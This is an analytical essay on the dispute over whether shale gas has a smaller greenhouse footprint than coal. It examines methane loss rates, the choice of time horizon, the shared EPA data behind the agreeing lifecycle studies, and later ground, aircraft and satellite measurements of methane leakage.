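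The formula leaves out the carbon dioxide from drilling, processing and pumping the gas, which adds 25 to 40 grams by the Cornell group's figures. It also doesn't cover coal, whose mines release methane too. The coal median of 980 grams includes mine methane, about 5% of the total, but at a 100-year GWP. Over 20 years the same methane counts about three times as much, which raises coal's footprint to roughly 1,090 grams. The right-hand column should be compared with that figure rather than 980.

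With both corrections, gas becomes worse than coal at a loss rate of about 14% on a 100-year horizon and a little over 6% on a 20-year horizon. The 2014 verdict is solid in finding that gas has a smaller footprint than coal for electricity over 100 years, since this is true even at the top of the Cornell range. But its figure of "about half of coal" holds only if losses are low. The harmonized median of 470 corresponds to a loss of about 2%, while at a loss of 7.9% gas has almost three-quarters of coal's footprint.

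The formula also shows that the Cornell estimates in Heath and colleagues use a 100-year GWP, although a footnote there gives it as a 20-year GWP. With the Cornell group's 100-year value of 33 and about 30 grams for drilling, processing and pumping, the formula gives roughly 550 and 750 grams, close to the 554 and 758 in the "published" column. With the 20-year value, it gives about 890 and 1,530 grams. The harmonized figures therefore don't test the Cornell group's most alarming claim, which concerned the 20-year period.

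### Twenty years or a hundred

Howarth and colleagues' claim that shale gas is clearly worse than coal depends on their 20-year figures. Over 100 years, they estimated that its greenhouse gas footprint per unit of heat was between 18% below that of deep-mined coal and 15% above that of surface-mined coal. They called the 20-year period critical because the world needs to slow warming in the coming decades.

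Cathles and colleagues pointed out that the source cited for this view, a conference abstract, was about methane from tropical deforestation and burning vegetation, and did not discuss replacing coal with gas. They argued for a 100-year horizon on the grounds that carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere and methane doesn't. In their later rejoinder, they said they preferred 100 years because they gave long-term climate change a higher priority. Most other analysts also used 100 years, and Heath and colleagues did so to follow the standards for lifecycle assessment. Using the same horizon makes studies easier to compare, but it doesn't justify giving the next 20 years less weight.

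The Cornell group answered that warming over the next few decades could do permanent damage. They cited projections that warming could reach 1.5°C within 18 years unless governments cut methane and other short-lived pollutants. They feared that further warming would thaw permafrost, which would release more methane and cause still more warming.

Cathles and colleagues reasonably replied that if gas is also better than coal over 20 years, replacing coal lowers the risk of passing such a tipping point too. But whether gas is better over 20 years depends on the loss rate. If both fuels are burned in modern plants, gas is better at the bottom of the Cornell range and worse at the top.

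Two papers tried to avoid picking a period. In *Assessing the greenhouse impact of natural gas*, Cathles (2012) modelled the temperature year by year instead of using GWPs. In his main scenario, gas replaces coal and new oil use during the first half of a transition, and low-carbon sources replace most of the gas in the second half. If about 1% of production is lost, this scenario achieves about 40% of the reduction in warming that an immediate switch to low-carbon sources would. Gas remains better than business as usual until losses pass 12% of production for a 50-year transition, 19% for a 100-year transition and 30% for a 200-year one. If methane warms as strongly as the Cornell group assumed, the limit for a 50-year transition falls to about 7.4%, just inside the group's range of loss estimates.

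This is more realistic than using a single GWP, but the answer still depends on a length of time, now that of the transition. It also assumes that gas use falls on schedule. Either side can cite the 40%, since it is a large benefit compared with continuing to burn coal but a poor one if wind, solar or nuclear power could be built just as quickly.

Alvarez, Pacala and colleagues (2012) came closer to removing the choice of time period in *Greater focus needed on methane leakage from natural gas infrastructure*, by comparing the cumulative heating effect of competing technologies over time. Heath and colleagues report their finding that gas-fired electricity is better for the climate than coal-fired electricity over every period, starting immediately, if less than 3.2% of the gas leaks. This is a strict test, because methane's effect relative to carbon dioxide is greatest just after its release.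 People who care about different periods can agree that gas is better if leakage is below that threshold. At higher leakage rates, gas is worse than coal at first and better later, so they have to decide how long they are willing to wait.

The bottom of the Cornell range, 3.6%, is slightly above the threshold. But about 0.35 percentage points of it come from local distribution pipes, and large power plants usually take their gas directly from long-distance pipelines. Without the local pipes, the figure is about 3.25%, almost exactly at the threshold.

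### Heat or electricity

For the same amount of heat, coal releases about 1.8 times as much carbon dioxide as gas, and the gap is wider for the same amount of electricity. Howarth and colleagues compared the fuels mainly by heat, but in a short passage on electricity they wrote that the footprint of shale gas "approaches or exceeds" coal's by that measure too.

Cathles and colleagues considered heat the wrong basis. Power plants burn almost all of America's coal, so that is where gas would replace it, and nobody is likely to replace a gas boiler with a coal one. The Cornell group replied that only about 30% of American gas went to power plants and most of the rest provided heat. They also expected shale gas mainly to replace conventional gas as the older fields ran down.

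Cathles and colleagues were right to compare gas with coal per unit of electricity, the only sensible unit when a power company is deciding whether to replace a coal plant. The Cornell group was right that this decision concerns a minority of the gas. But that doesn't justify comparing gas with coal by heat, because a household that heats with gas isn't choosing between the two. Oil is a more useful comparison for heating or transport. By the Cornell figures, the footprint of shale gas is 1.5 to 2.5 times that of oil over 20 years, and from about the same to 35% larger over 100 years. The question of what the gas replaces came up again in the later dispute over liquefied gas exports.

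The result of a comparison by electricity also depends on the choice of power plants. Cathles and colleagues compared a new gas plant that is 60% efficient with an old coal plant that is 30% efficient, which doubles the advantage gas has when the fuels are compared by heat. With these plants, gas is worse than surface-mined coal over 100 years only if methane losses exceed 17.1%, and worse than deep-mined coal only if they exceed 18.2%. When the fuels are compared by heat, using the same GWP, the limit is 5.5%.

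Cathles and colleagues defended the pairing as a forecast. Gas plants are cheap to build, so they expected companies to use them to replace their oldest coal plants. That is plausible, but the pairing favors gas too much if a company is choosing between a new gas plant and a new coal plant. They also tried a harder test, comparing a 50% efficient gas plant with an advanced coal design that no one had yet built, and gas still had about half the footprint. Their conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the favorable pairing over 100 years and at low loss rates.

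### Facts and questions

The next table separates the effect of the loss rate from the effects of the chosen period and unit. Each entry is the footprint of gas divided by that of coal, so gas is worse when the entry is above 1. The entries use the carbon contents and coal-mine methane in Cathles's paper, the GWPs of 105 and 33 that both sides used in their main exchange, and, for electricity, efficiencies of 60% for gas plants and 30% for coal plants. They leave out the smaller emissions from drilling and transport.

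| | 2.2% lost | 3.6% lost | 7.9% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, 20 years | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Heat, 100 years | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Electricity, 20 years | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Electricity, 100 years | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The two best-known claims are in opposite corners, and both can come from correct arithmetic. Shale gas is twice as bad as coal in the top right and a third as bad in the bottom left.

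The columns differ in their loss rate, which is a matter of fact. Only one rate can be right for a given set of wells in a given year, and better measurement can find it. The GWP for a stated period and the efficiency of a particular plant are also matters of fact. The rows correspond to different questions, and no measurement of methane can show which one a government should ask. Harmonization put every study in the bottom row, although with less generous plant efficiencies, and it could not show which column was right.

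Some disagreements are partly about measurement and partly about judgment. Engineers can measure the efficiency of any plant, but which two plants to compare depends on the decision being made and on a forecast of which plants companies will close. Comparing a 51% efficient gas plant with a 37% efficient coal plant raises the entry for electricity over 20 years at a 7.9% loss from 1.0 to 1.4.

The choice of period and unit also matters less when losses are low. At a 7.9% loss rate, gas ranges from half as bad as coal to twice as bad, depending on the row. At 2.2%, gas is better than coal in every row, so the two sides could agree on that without settling which period or unit to use.

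## Whether the agreeing studies were independent

Seven of the eight teams agreed, but how much their agreement counts depends on whether each could have gone wrong independently of the others. Heath and colleagues called the eight studies "independently constructed", but in their conclusions they also described them as "drawing on common but empirically limited datasets". Both descriptions are fair, because the teams built their own models but used many of the same numbers in them.

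### One document behind seven studies

Seven of the eight studies, including the Cornell one, took key data from EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reporting from the Petroleum and Natural Gas Industry*. The agency wrote this technical document in 2010 to support a new rule on company reporting, and it contains the disputed emission factor for completing a fractured well. The data sources and loss rates in the table come from Heath and colleagues. *Defining the Shale Gas Life Cycle* (Branosky, Stevens and Forbes, 2012), a comparison by the World Resources Institute, an environmental think tank, is the source for most of the authors' institutions. Loss rates are methane lost as a share of all gas produced, by mass.

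| Study | Institution | Key data sources | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howarth | Cornell University | EPA document; GAO audit | 2.8–6.2% |
| Skone | National Energy Technology Laboratory | EPA document; own data collection | 3.9% |
| Hultman | University of Maryland | EPA document; EPA inventory | 2.8% |
| Jiang | Carnegie Mellon University | Own data collection; an earlier gas study | 2.2%, plus losses before production |
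| Burnham | Argonne National Laboratory | EPA document | 2.0% |
| Laurenzi | ExxonMobil | EPA document; records of XTO, its gas subsidiary | 1.4% |
| Heath | National Renewable Energy Laboratory | EPA document; Texas state inventories | 1.3% |
| Stephenson | Shell | EPA document; own data collection | 0.66% |

Jiang's study is only a partial exception, because it relies on the earlier gas study for everything after the well starts producing. Three of Jiang's co-authors had helped write that earlier study, which used EPA emission estimates.

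The EPA document raised the emission factors for a handful of sources but kept most of the others from the 1996 study. The changes more than doubled the estimate for gas and oil production in 2006, from 90 to 198 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, while the estimate for local distribution stayed at 27.3 million. According to the EPA, the 1996 study was also the basis for most methane estimates in state inventories, the American Petroleum Institute's handbook and the pipeline industry's guidelines. An analyst who distrusted the EPA and used the industry's handbook instead would therefore mostly have been using the EPA's old numbers.

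Even so, the loss rates differ by a factor of nine. The teams studied different gas fields, used different parts of the document, and disagreed about what to count. Branosky and colleagues found that Jiang estimated production-stage emissions at 9.70 grams of CO2-equivalent per megajoule and Stephenson estimated them at 1.17, partly because only Jiang included liquids unloading.

Studies with very different loss rates could agree that gas has about half the footprint of coal because most of gas's footprint is carbon dioxide from the power plant, about 360 grams per kilowatt-hour in every harmonized estimate. Subtracting that leaves between 74 and 157 grams in the seven later studies, a twofold range, and 207 and 386 grams in the Cornell cases. So the studies agreed closely on the carbon dioxide from burning gas, which nobody disputed, and much less closely on everything else.

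### Who wrote the studies and who paid

Three of the eight studies came from US Department of Energy laboratories, three from universities and two from oil companies. The Park Foundation funded the Cornell work. In a companion report, *Indirect Emissions of Carbon Dioxide from Marcellus Shale Gas Development* (2011), Santoro, Howarth and Ingraffea also acknowledged funding from a Cornell endowment.

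The Joint Institute for Strategic Energy Analysis paid for the harmonization and employed its authors. The harmonization grew out of a project that the Department of Energy had funded. Heath had led one of the eight studies, and he and O'Donoughue had also worked on the reviews that provided the comparison figures for coal and conventional gas. The authors declared no conflict of interest. Removing Heath's study raises the median for shale gas only from 470 to about 484 grams, still about half of coal's 980.

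The highest and lowest estimates fit what one might guess from the researchers' positions. The oil companies produced two of the three lowest loss rates, and the Cornell group, which had argued publicly against treating gas as a bridge fuel, produced the highest. But the government laboratories and the other universities had no obvious common interest, and they also found that gas had a smaller footprint than coal, so funding bias is a poor explanation of the agreement. Shared data is a better explanation, because researchers with different funders can copy the same number.

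### How alone Howarth was

In their 2012 reply to Cathles, the Cornell group converted the published estimates of methane losses from shale gas into grams of methane carbon per megajoule of heat. On this scale, 0.15 is a loss of about 1%.

| Estimate | Methane losses (g C/MJ) |
|---|---|
| Howarth | 0.55–1.2 |
| EPA inventory, April 2011 | 0.60 |
| Hultman | 0.57 |
| Skone | 0.37 |
| Jiang | 0.30 |
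| Burnham | about 0.3 |

In this table, the EPA and Hultman estimates both fall within Howarth's range, though near the bottom. They aren't two independent sources of support for him. Hultman's key sources were both EPA documents, and Howarth's group had used some of the same company slides as the EPA to estimate completion losses. If shared data weakens the consensus against Howarth, it also weakens the support for him.

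The Cornell group derived the 0.60, which the EPA did not publish either. *Calculations and Information in Support of Table 1* sets out the steps. The group divided the EPA's 2009 emissions from completing and refracturing unconventional wells by shale and coal-bed gas production in the same regions and year, which gave 0.26. Routine losses added 0.17, processing 0.03 and pipelines 0.13.

That calculation divides by a single year's production instead of lifetime production, which exaggerates completion losses during a drilling boom and pushes the result up. The group recognized the problem and included coal-bed gas to reduce it.

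The other choice was how to account for flaring. The EPA subtracted the effect of flaring from production emissions as a lump sum, and the group credited all of it to routine losses, which they spread over the whole country's gas. At the time, the EPA thought companies vented only about half of completion gas and flared the rest. Crediting the flared half to completions instead lowers 0.60 to about 0.5, just below Howarth's range. With the EPA's later estimate that companies vented 85%, the figure is 0.57, which is within the range.

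Skone's place is also uncertain. The Cornell group cited an analysis by David Hughes, who thought Skone's assumption of 3 billion cubic feet of gas over a well's lifetime was far too high and that 1 billion or less was more realistic. With Hughes's correction, Skone's estimate of losses comes close to Howarth's. Heath and colleagues later calculated a median of 2.2 billion for wells in active shale fields, so Skone's assumption was probably too high, but by less than Hughes thought. They also put the loss rate in a later report by Skone's team at 3.9%, well inside the Cornell range as they converted it.

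Howarth also wrote *Methane Emissions from Natural Gas Systems*, a background paper for the US National Climate Assessment, with prominent collaborators at NASA and Boston University. One of them, Drew Shindell of NASA, had led the 2009 study from which the Cornell group took its high global warming potentials. The paper shows that other scientists took Howarth's position seriously, but it is not a separate estimate.

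### The liquids-unloading figure

The EPA's estimate for liquids unloading shows what can happen when many studies depend on one number. The 1996 factor was 1.02 tonnes of methane per well per year. The 2010 document raised it to 11 tonnes. When the agency revised its inventory in 2011, its national estimate rose from 185,569 tonnes to 4,554,417, an increase of 24 times, according to API/ANGA's *Information on Gas Well Liquids Unloading* (2012), a set of slides by two industry groups. Unloading went from 6% of the methane from gas production to 51%. (Spread over all conventional wells, including the majority that never vent, the new total comes to about 10 tonnes each, close to the document's factor.)

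The EPA had assumed that 41% of conventional wells vented gas to remove water, about 39 times a year for three hours each time, and that shale wells never did. Heath and colleagues noted that most of the lifecycle studies used both assumptions, though with different interpretations of the venting figure.

This mattered most for the comparison between shale and conventional gas, where the differences were small. Carnegie Mellon University reported that Jiang's team found total emissions only about 3% higher for shale gas. Adding a large unloading figure for conventional wells alone could easily reverse a difference that small. Burnham's study found that shale gas was cleaner, and the Cornell group attributed this largely to the unloading assumption.

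The survey that led the EPA to cut its estimate covered members of the American Petroleum Institute and America's Natural Gas Alliance. Shires and Lev-On (2012), in *Characterizing Pivotal Sources of Methane Emissions from Natural Gas Production*, estimated national emissions from unloading at 319,664 tonnes. The slides make it possible to trace the difference:

| | EPA | Industry survey |
|---|---|---|
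| Wells that vent | 179,391 | 65,669 |
| Hours of venting per well per year | 116 | 38 with a plunger lift, 62 without |
| Methane per venting well (thousand cubic feet per year) | 1,317 | 254 |

A plunger lift is a piston that gas pressure pushes up the well, forcing out the water above it. The survey found 2.7 times fewer venting wells than the EPA had assumed, and each released 5.2 times less methane, so the estimate of their total emissions was 14 times lower.

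The survey called for caution because the members had believed before it began that the EPA's estimates were too high, and they supplied the data themselves. Their estimate also changed. In June, Oil & Gas Journal's *Survey finds methane emissions from fracing half of EPA estimates* (2012) reported an earlier version of the survey that put unloading emissions 86% below the EPA's figure. By September the industry had roughly halved its own estimate, to 93% below the EPA's.

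The EPA adopted the survey data anyway. Its new estimate for 2011 was 5.4 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, compared with roughly 95 million for 2009 under the old method. EPA's *Overview of Updates to the Natural Gas Sector Emissions Calculations* (2013) then compared the new estimate with the first mandatory reports from companies, which totaled 6.0 million. The reports should have given a lower total, because smaller facilities were exempt. They supported the survey's average per well but showed more wells venting, especially in the Rocky Mountains. The survey-based estimate was therefore much closer than the old one, but probably a little too low. Companies had also calculated the reported emissions, so the reports were a useful check but hardly an independent one. The agency revised its unloading estimates again in EPA's *Inventory of U.S. Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Sinks 1990-2015*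 (2017).

Every study that had used the 2011 figure was now out of date on this point, however careful the work. Harmonization only partly fixed this, because Heath and colleagues did not change unloading estimates that a study already contained. Some of their harmonized figures for conventional gas therefore still include a number that the EPA had abandoned. In Heath's own study, shale gas went from 3% cleaner than conventional gas to 2% dirtier, partly because harmonization added unloading to shale gas. In Burnham's study, shale gas is still 7% cleaner, probably because the estimate for conventional gas still includes the old unloading figure.

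The error had made gas look worse than it was. Shared data can push a group of studies in either direction.

### How much seven studies are worth

Suppose that n studies estimate the same quantity, that each has an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two studies have a correlation of ρ. Taking the average cancels much of the error that is peculiar to each study but none of the error they have in common:

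variance of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

To get this, add the n variances to the n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², and divide by n². Independent studies would give σ²/n. Comparing the two expressions shows how many independent studies the group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Seven studies with a correlation of 0.5 count as 7/4, or 1.75.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Seven studies count as | Most that any number of studies can count as |
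|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The 0.5 is only an illustration, and nobody has estimated the true correlation for the shale gas studies. A value of 0.5 would mean that half the variance in each study's error came from something all the studies shared. The correlation must also differ from one part of the footprint to another. If two teams copy the same pipeline factor, their errors for pipelines have a correlation near 1, but their errors for wells may be almost unrelated if each team used its own records from different wells.

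The right-hand column matters more than the exact value of ρ. If ρ is 0.5, a hundred more studies of the same kind would still provide less evidence than two independent ones. A single study with a different source of error could add more.

An analyst also can't detect the problem from how closely the studies agree, because shared error shifts all their results together and doesn't appear in the spread between them. With seven studies and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, someone who used that spread to judge the accuracy of the average would put its standard error at about a third of its true size. But the formula assumes that every study estimates the same quantity. The shale gas teams studied different fields and years, so some of their disagreement was real variation and not error.

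### Whether agreement among models is evidence

Philosophers of science discuss the same problem as one of robustness, which means that a result holds across different models or methods. The best-known version of the idea comes from the biologist Richard Levins in 1966. He argued that every model simplifies and is in that sense false, but that a result may be true if several models agree on it, because truth lies at "the intersection of independent lies".

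It is hard to say what makes studies "independent". *A crack in the track of the Hubble Constant* (2022), a philosophical study of a dispute in cosmology, points out that models of the same target presumably have to share some core assumptions to be comparable. Michael Weisberg, who defends robustness, asks for a sufficiently varied set of models. According to *Grounds for trust* (2019), if such a set agrees on a result, the real system very likely behaves that way too. But someone still has to decide how much the models must vary, and in which respects.

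Others doubt that agreement among models is evidence at all. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024) counts Nancy Cartwright, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober, and James Woodward among the sceptics. Cartwright accepts that if several different instruments give the same reading, it would be a strange coincidence unless they were detecting the same thing, but she denies that this argument carries over to models. Orzack and Sober worry that models may agree because of something they have in common rather than because of anything in the world, which closely fits the shale gas case.

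Jonah Schupbach gives the strongest answer, and it does not require complete independence. He argues that a new study adds support when it could have shown that the earlier studies agreed for some reason other than being right. Studies that share some data can do this if they differ on the point in question. This seems right, and it gives a better test than counting studies or shared references. We can list the ways the shale gas studies might have agreed by mistake and check whether any of the studies could have detected each one.

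The studies did test some of these explanations. Hultman and Burnham divided a year's national emissions by that year's production, whereas Jiang, Skone, Stephenson and Laurenzi followed a typical well through its life. Both methods found lower emissions from gas than from coal, so the result probably didn't depend on the method of calculation. It probably didn't depend on the EPA's new factors either, because those were high, which raised the estimates for gas, and the studies that added company data mostly found lower losses. However, those studies relied on Shell and ExxonMobil for evidence about their own industry.

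The agreement is therefore fairly good evidence that gas-fired electricity has a smaller footprint than coal over 100 years. It is much weaker evidence about the loss rate, because every study assumed, without testing it, that listing sources and adding up their typical emissions gives the total. If a few sites leak far more than the rest, typical figures miss most of what those sites emit. Heath and colleagues warned that the emission factors in inventories and lifecycle studies did not yet account for such sites. The satellite project MethaneSAT has since reported a loss rate of 2.4% of gross gas production across American oil and gas regions, more than double the EPA's figure.

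## What measurement from the ground, air and orbit found

Checking whether a list of typical sources adds up to the right total requires measuring the methane that escapes. Since 2011 researchers have done this on the ground, from aircraft and from satellites. These methods go wrong in different ways, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement among assessments that share an emission factor.

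### How the methods work

A crew on the ground can check a well site's valves and fittings one by one and measure each leak. One common instrument sucks in the air around a leak fast enough to catch all the escaping gas, then multiplies the share of gas in that air by the rate of airflow to get the leak rate. These measurements show which parts are leaking and add up to a total for the site. But the crew misses whatever it can't reach or doesn't think to check, and it usually needs the company's permission to be there.

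The crew can also measure the whole site at once from downwind. Some of the studies that *Methane emissions from US low production oil and natural gas well sites* reviews did this by releasing a second gas, called a tracer, close to the source at a known rate. The wind dilutes both gases equally, so

site emissions = tracer release rate × (excess methane ÷ excess tracer)

If the crew releases 10 litres of tracer a minute and finds three times as much excess methane as tracer downwind, the site is emitting 30 litres of methane a minute. That total includes leaks nobody knew about, but only those active during the visit.

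An aircraft can do something similar for a whole gas field. The pilot flies upwind and downwind of the field, and the difference in methane gives the emissions:

field emissions = wind speed × plume width × depth of the mixed air × excess methane

Suppose the wind blows over a gas field at 5 metres per second, the plume is 50 kilometres wide and 1.5 kilometres deep, and each cubic metre of air in it holds an extra 20 micrograms of methane. The field is then emitting 7.5 kilograms a second, or 27 tonnes an hour. That extra methane is less than 2% of what the air already contains. A 20% error in the wind speed causes a 20% error in the answer. Researchers must also subtract methane from cattle and landfills. Ethane helps with this because natural gas contains it and cattle don't emit it.

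Satellites measure how much reflected sunlight the methane below them absorbs. *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins* (Williams, Benmergui and colleagues, 2026) divides these satellites into two kinds. Point source imagers can identify a single leaking facility, but only if the leak is large. Area mappers also detect the combined methane from many small leaks, but in much less spatial detail.

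An area mapper sees methane in the air, not where it came from, so researchers work backwards with a calculation called an inversion. They start from an existing inventory, which they call the prior, and use a computer model of the weather to predict the methane the satellite should see. Then they adjust the emissions until the prediction fits the observations better. Estrada, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying national, state, and oil/gas field methane emissions and trends*, used the EPA's inventory as the prior for the United States. For a single area, their method amounts to finding the emissions x that minimize

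(x − prior)² / σ_prior² + γ × (observed methane − Kx)² / σ_obs²

Here K is the extra methane the model predicts per unit of emissions, the two σ terms are the uncertainties of the prior and of the observations, and γ is a weight that stops the calculation from fitting noise. The solution lies between the prior and the value that the observations alone would give:

estimate = prior + a × (value from observations alone − prior)

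The sensitivity a runs from 0, when the satellite adds nothing, to 1, when the prior no longer matters. With a prior of 100, observations that alone imply 200, and a sensitivity of 0.6, the estimate is 160. For national totals by sector, Estrada and colleagues report sensitivities of 0.3 to 0.7, with oil and gas among the highest. Their result is therefore not fully independent of the EPA's, and if the inventory is too low, the inversion will tend to correct it by too little.

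### Completions at 27 wells

Nobody in the original dispute had measured the gas that escapes while a fractured well is being completed. Allen, Torres and colleagues did so at 27 wells, as part of a campaign covering 190 sites, and published the results in *Measurements of methane emissions at natural gas production sites* (2013). The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an environmental charity, and nine gas producers sponsored the work and gave the team access to the sites.

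The 27 completions released between 0.01 and 17 tonnes of methane each and averaged 1.7 tonnes. The EPA's inventory at the time assumed an average of 81 tonnes. Howarth and colleagues had assumed far more. Even the lowest of the four basin figures they averaged, 255,000 cubic metres per well in the Uinta, comes to about 170 tonnes.

These results are better evidence of the share of gas that crews vented than of how much gas came up. *Methane Research*, the Environmental Defense Fund's summary of 16 projects it coordinated, reports that the equipment captured 99% of the methane that crews had previously vented. If that held at all 27 wells, an average release of 1.7 tonnes means that about 170 tonnes came up per well, the same as the Uinta figure. This rough calculation suggests that the 2011 volumes were of the right order of magnitude outside the Haynesville. The assumption that crews vented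 all of the gas was badly wrong for these wells.

Emissions at other wells may have been different. The Shale Gas Information Platform pointed out that the companies knew about the measurements and probably followed good practice, so the study shows how low emissions can be rather than their usual level. About three weeks after publication, the team corrected its conflict-of-interest statement to disclose links to the gas industry.

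Allen and colleagues also found that leaks from equipment, and from controllers that use gas pressure to move valves, were as large as the EPA inventory's figures or larger. These leaks partly offset the low completion losses, so the total for the sources measured was 957,000 tonnes a year, compared with about 1.2 million in the inventory. Using EPA figures for the other production sources, they put losses from gas production at 0.42% of gross output, excluding losses from processing plants and pipelines.

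### The disputed sampler

Touché Howard, an engineer not to be confused with Howarth, thought the team's instrument had failed. He had developed a sampler of this type in the 1990s, and another company later sold a version with different components as the Hi Flow Sampler. The Hi Flow has one sensor for air containing up to 5% gas and another for higher concentrations. In *University of Texas study underestimates national methane emissions*, Howard (2015) argued that the Hi Flow sometimes failed to switch to the second sensor, so it recorded large leaks as small ones.

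The failure seemed to occur when the gas contained substantial amounts of hydrocarbons other than methane. At sites where the gas was more than 91% methane, 68 of the team's 510 readings were above the level at which the sampler should switch sensors, compared with only 4 of 259 at the other sites. Colorado's stricter rules might have explained some of this gap, but it remained when Howard left out the Rocky Mountain sites.

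In March 2014 he tested the team's own sampler with them. After about 20 minutes it began to give concentrations 11 to 57 times too low, and it worked again once the team recalibrated it. The test showed that this sampler could fail, but not how often it had failed during the study, when it ran older software.

Howard also re-examined 19 sites where the team had used a tracer. Across all 19, the tracer total was 26.8 cubic feet of methane a minute and the on-site total was nearly the same, at 26.0. But the on-site figures were 44% higher than the tracer's at the four sites with almost pure methane, and 51% lower at the nine low-methane sites where the sampler supplied at least a fifth of the on-site total. The overall totals matched because these errors offset each other. Howard estimated that sampler readings at low-methane sites were three to five times too low.

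Allen said he had seen no evidence of these sensor failures. The researcher who oversaw his measurements accepted that the sampler could fail, but thought it did so less often than Howard claimed. EPA scientists had seen a similar malfunction in 2011. The agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, concluded in *EPA Did Not Use Allegedly Flawed Studies to Estimate Methane Emissions* (2018) that too little testing had been done to say how common the problem was. It also found that the EPA had not used the data in its inventory.

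Howard was probably right that the sampler missed large leaks, since a follow-up study using installed gas meters did not reproduce the pattern and found large emitters more common at low-methane sites. But correcting the error would not raise the team's figure to the 2011 estimate. Sampler readings made up 41% of the team's national total for production, so even if true emissions were five times every reading, the loss would rise only from 0.42% to about 1.1%. The 2011 paper's lowest estimate for shale was 2.2% for the same stages of production. Howard's criticism also concerned wells already in operation, not the 27 completions.

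### Reconciling the ground and the air

In 2014 a team led by Adam Brandt of Stanford University reviewed more than 200 studies of methane from gas systems and other sources. Brandt said that people who went out and measured methane fairly consistently found more than they expected. Aircraft surveys often gave much higher totals than inventories. Over Colorado's Denver-Julesburg basin, for example, one survey found three times the emissions that EPA data implied. Either the inventories were missing sources or the surveys were counting something else.

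EDF brought 12 research teams to the Barnett shale in Texas in October 2013 to measure the same field by different methods. *Reconciling divergent estimates of oil and gas methane emissions* (Zavala-Araiza et al., 2015) combined their results and reported that the ground and air totals for oil and gas agreed to within 10%. For the ground total, the researchers had used a fuller count of facilities and a better statistical treatment of large sources. They had also repeated the flights and used ethane to separate gas leaks from other methane in the air total. The loss was 1.5% of the region's gas production, 90% more than the EPA's inventory implied, so the inventory was too low for this field, as the aircraft measurements had indicated.

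In the Fayetteville shale in Arkansas, the time of measurement also mattered. Vaughn and colleagues, in *Temporal variability largely explains top-down/bottom-up difference in methane emission estimates* (2018), compared the two methods hour by hour, using operators' records of activity at the wells. Liquids unloading, which crews did by hand at a small fraction of wells, made the field's emission rate vary by a factor of two. The rate peaked in mid-afternoon, when the aircraft were flying.

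Scaling up those flights to a full day would have overstated emissions. According to a conference summary of the work, *Comparing Top-down and Bottom-up Methane Emission Estimates* (2018), the two methods agreed during the flights but not at other times. Both were accurate, but they seemed to conflict because one described an afternoon and the other an average day. The same bias could affect aircraft surveys of other fields where crews do this kind of work by day, though it may not be as large there.

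### Why a few large leaks defeat an average

In the Barnett, 2% of oil and gas facilities produced half of the emissions at any given time. Researchers call such sites super-emitters, and these sites are much of the reason inventories built from emission factors were too low.

If 980 of 1,000 sites emit 1 kilogram of methane an hour and the other 20 emit 49, each group emits 980 kilograms an hour in total, and the true average is 1.96 per site. An inspector who visits 30 sites at random has a 55% chance of missing all 20 large emitters and getting an emission factor of 1, about half the true average. If the sample includes exactly one large emitter, the factor is 2.6, a third too high. Most samples of this size give an answer that is too low, and a few give one that is much too high.

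A random sample of 150 sites would cut the chance of missing every large emitter to 5%. But the samples behind emission factors were often not random, and a company that knows an inspector is coming may fix an obvious fault first. Environmental Defense Fund (2018) also noted that the worst 5% of sites may change from week to week or even from day to day, so a single search won't be enough.

Zavala-Araiza, Alvarez and colleagues (2017), in *Super-emitters in natural gas infrastructure are caused by abnormal process conditions*, tested whether adding up emissions from individual components could reproduce what researchers had measured at whole sites in the Barnett. They simulated emissions from every component at the region's production sites, and the total was only two-thirds of the site-based estimate. Some operations release a lot of gas by design, but researchers saw high emissions more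 than ten times as often as these operations could explain. The team concluded that the rest came from abnormal conditions such as malfunctions. Even an accurate count of equipment misses emissions of this kind, such as gas escaping from a tank hatch that someone left open.

### National estimates

Ramón Alvarez of EDF, who had led the 2012 paper with the 3.2% threshold, later led the main national estimate with co-authors including Zavala-Araiza and Allen. *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (2018) scaled up ground measurements of whole facilities and checked them against aircraft surveys of areas that produced about 30% of the country's gas. It estimated that 2.3% of gross gas production escaped, about 60% more than the EPA's inventory showed.

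Sherwin and colleagues (2024) used about a million aerial measurements of individual sites in six regions. Losses ranged from 0.75% of gas production in one region to nearly 10% in another, with an average of 2.95%. This is not a national average, because the six regions supplied about half of the country's onshore oil but less than a third of its gas. Oil producers often treat gas as a by-product, and they have less reason to keep it from escaping where pipelines lack capacity. Oil fields therefore tend to have high loss rates when losses are calculated as a share of gas production alone.

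MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues covered a larger share of production in *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production* (2026). In 2023 they flew an instrument called MethaneAIR at an altitude of 12 kilometres over parts of 12 basins that together accounted for 70% of onshore oil and gas production. Each flight mapped about 10,000 square kilometres in two hours. Losses averaged 1.6% of gross gas production. They were below 1% in the Appalachian and Haynesville basins and above 7% in the Uinta and Piceance, where many wells are old and produce little. Some basins had only one flight, and all the flights were in daylight.

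Estrada and colleagues used satellite data from 2019 to 2024 to estimate methane emissions from oil and gas across the contiguous United States. Emissions averaged 12.5 million tonnes a year, 64% above the EPA's inventory, with estimates ranging from 10.3 to 15.0 million across 42 versions of the calculation. The share of methane lost fell from 2.3% of dry gas production in 2019 to 1.9% in 2024, as production rose while emissions fell by about 1% a year. New Mexico's loss rate fell the most, from 4.3% to 1.7%.

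| Study | What it covers | Methane loss rate | Compared with the EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and colleagues | Gas production only, not processing or pipelines | 0.42% of gross production | 20% lower for the sources measured |
| Zavala-Araiza and colleagues, 2015 | Barnett shale | 1.5% of production | 90% higher |
| Alvarez and colleagues | National, whole supply chain | 2.3% of gross production | About 60% higher |
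| Sherwin and colleagues | Six regions | 2.95% of production | About three times as high |
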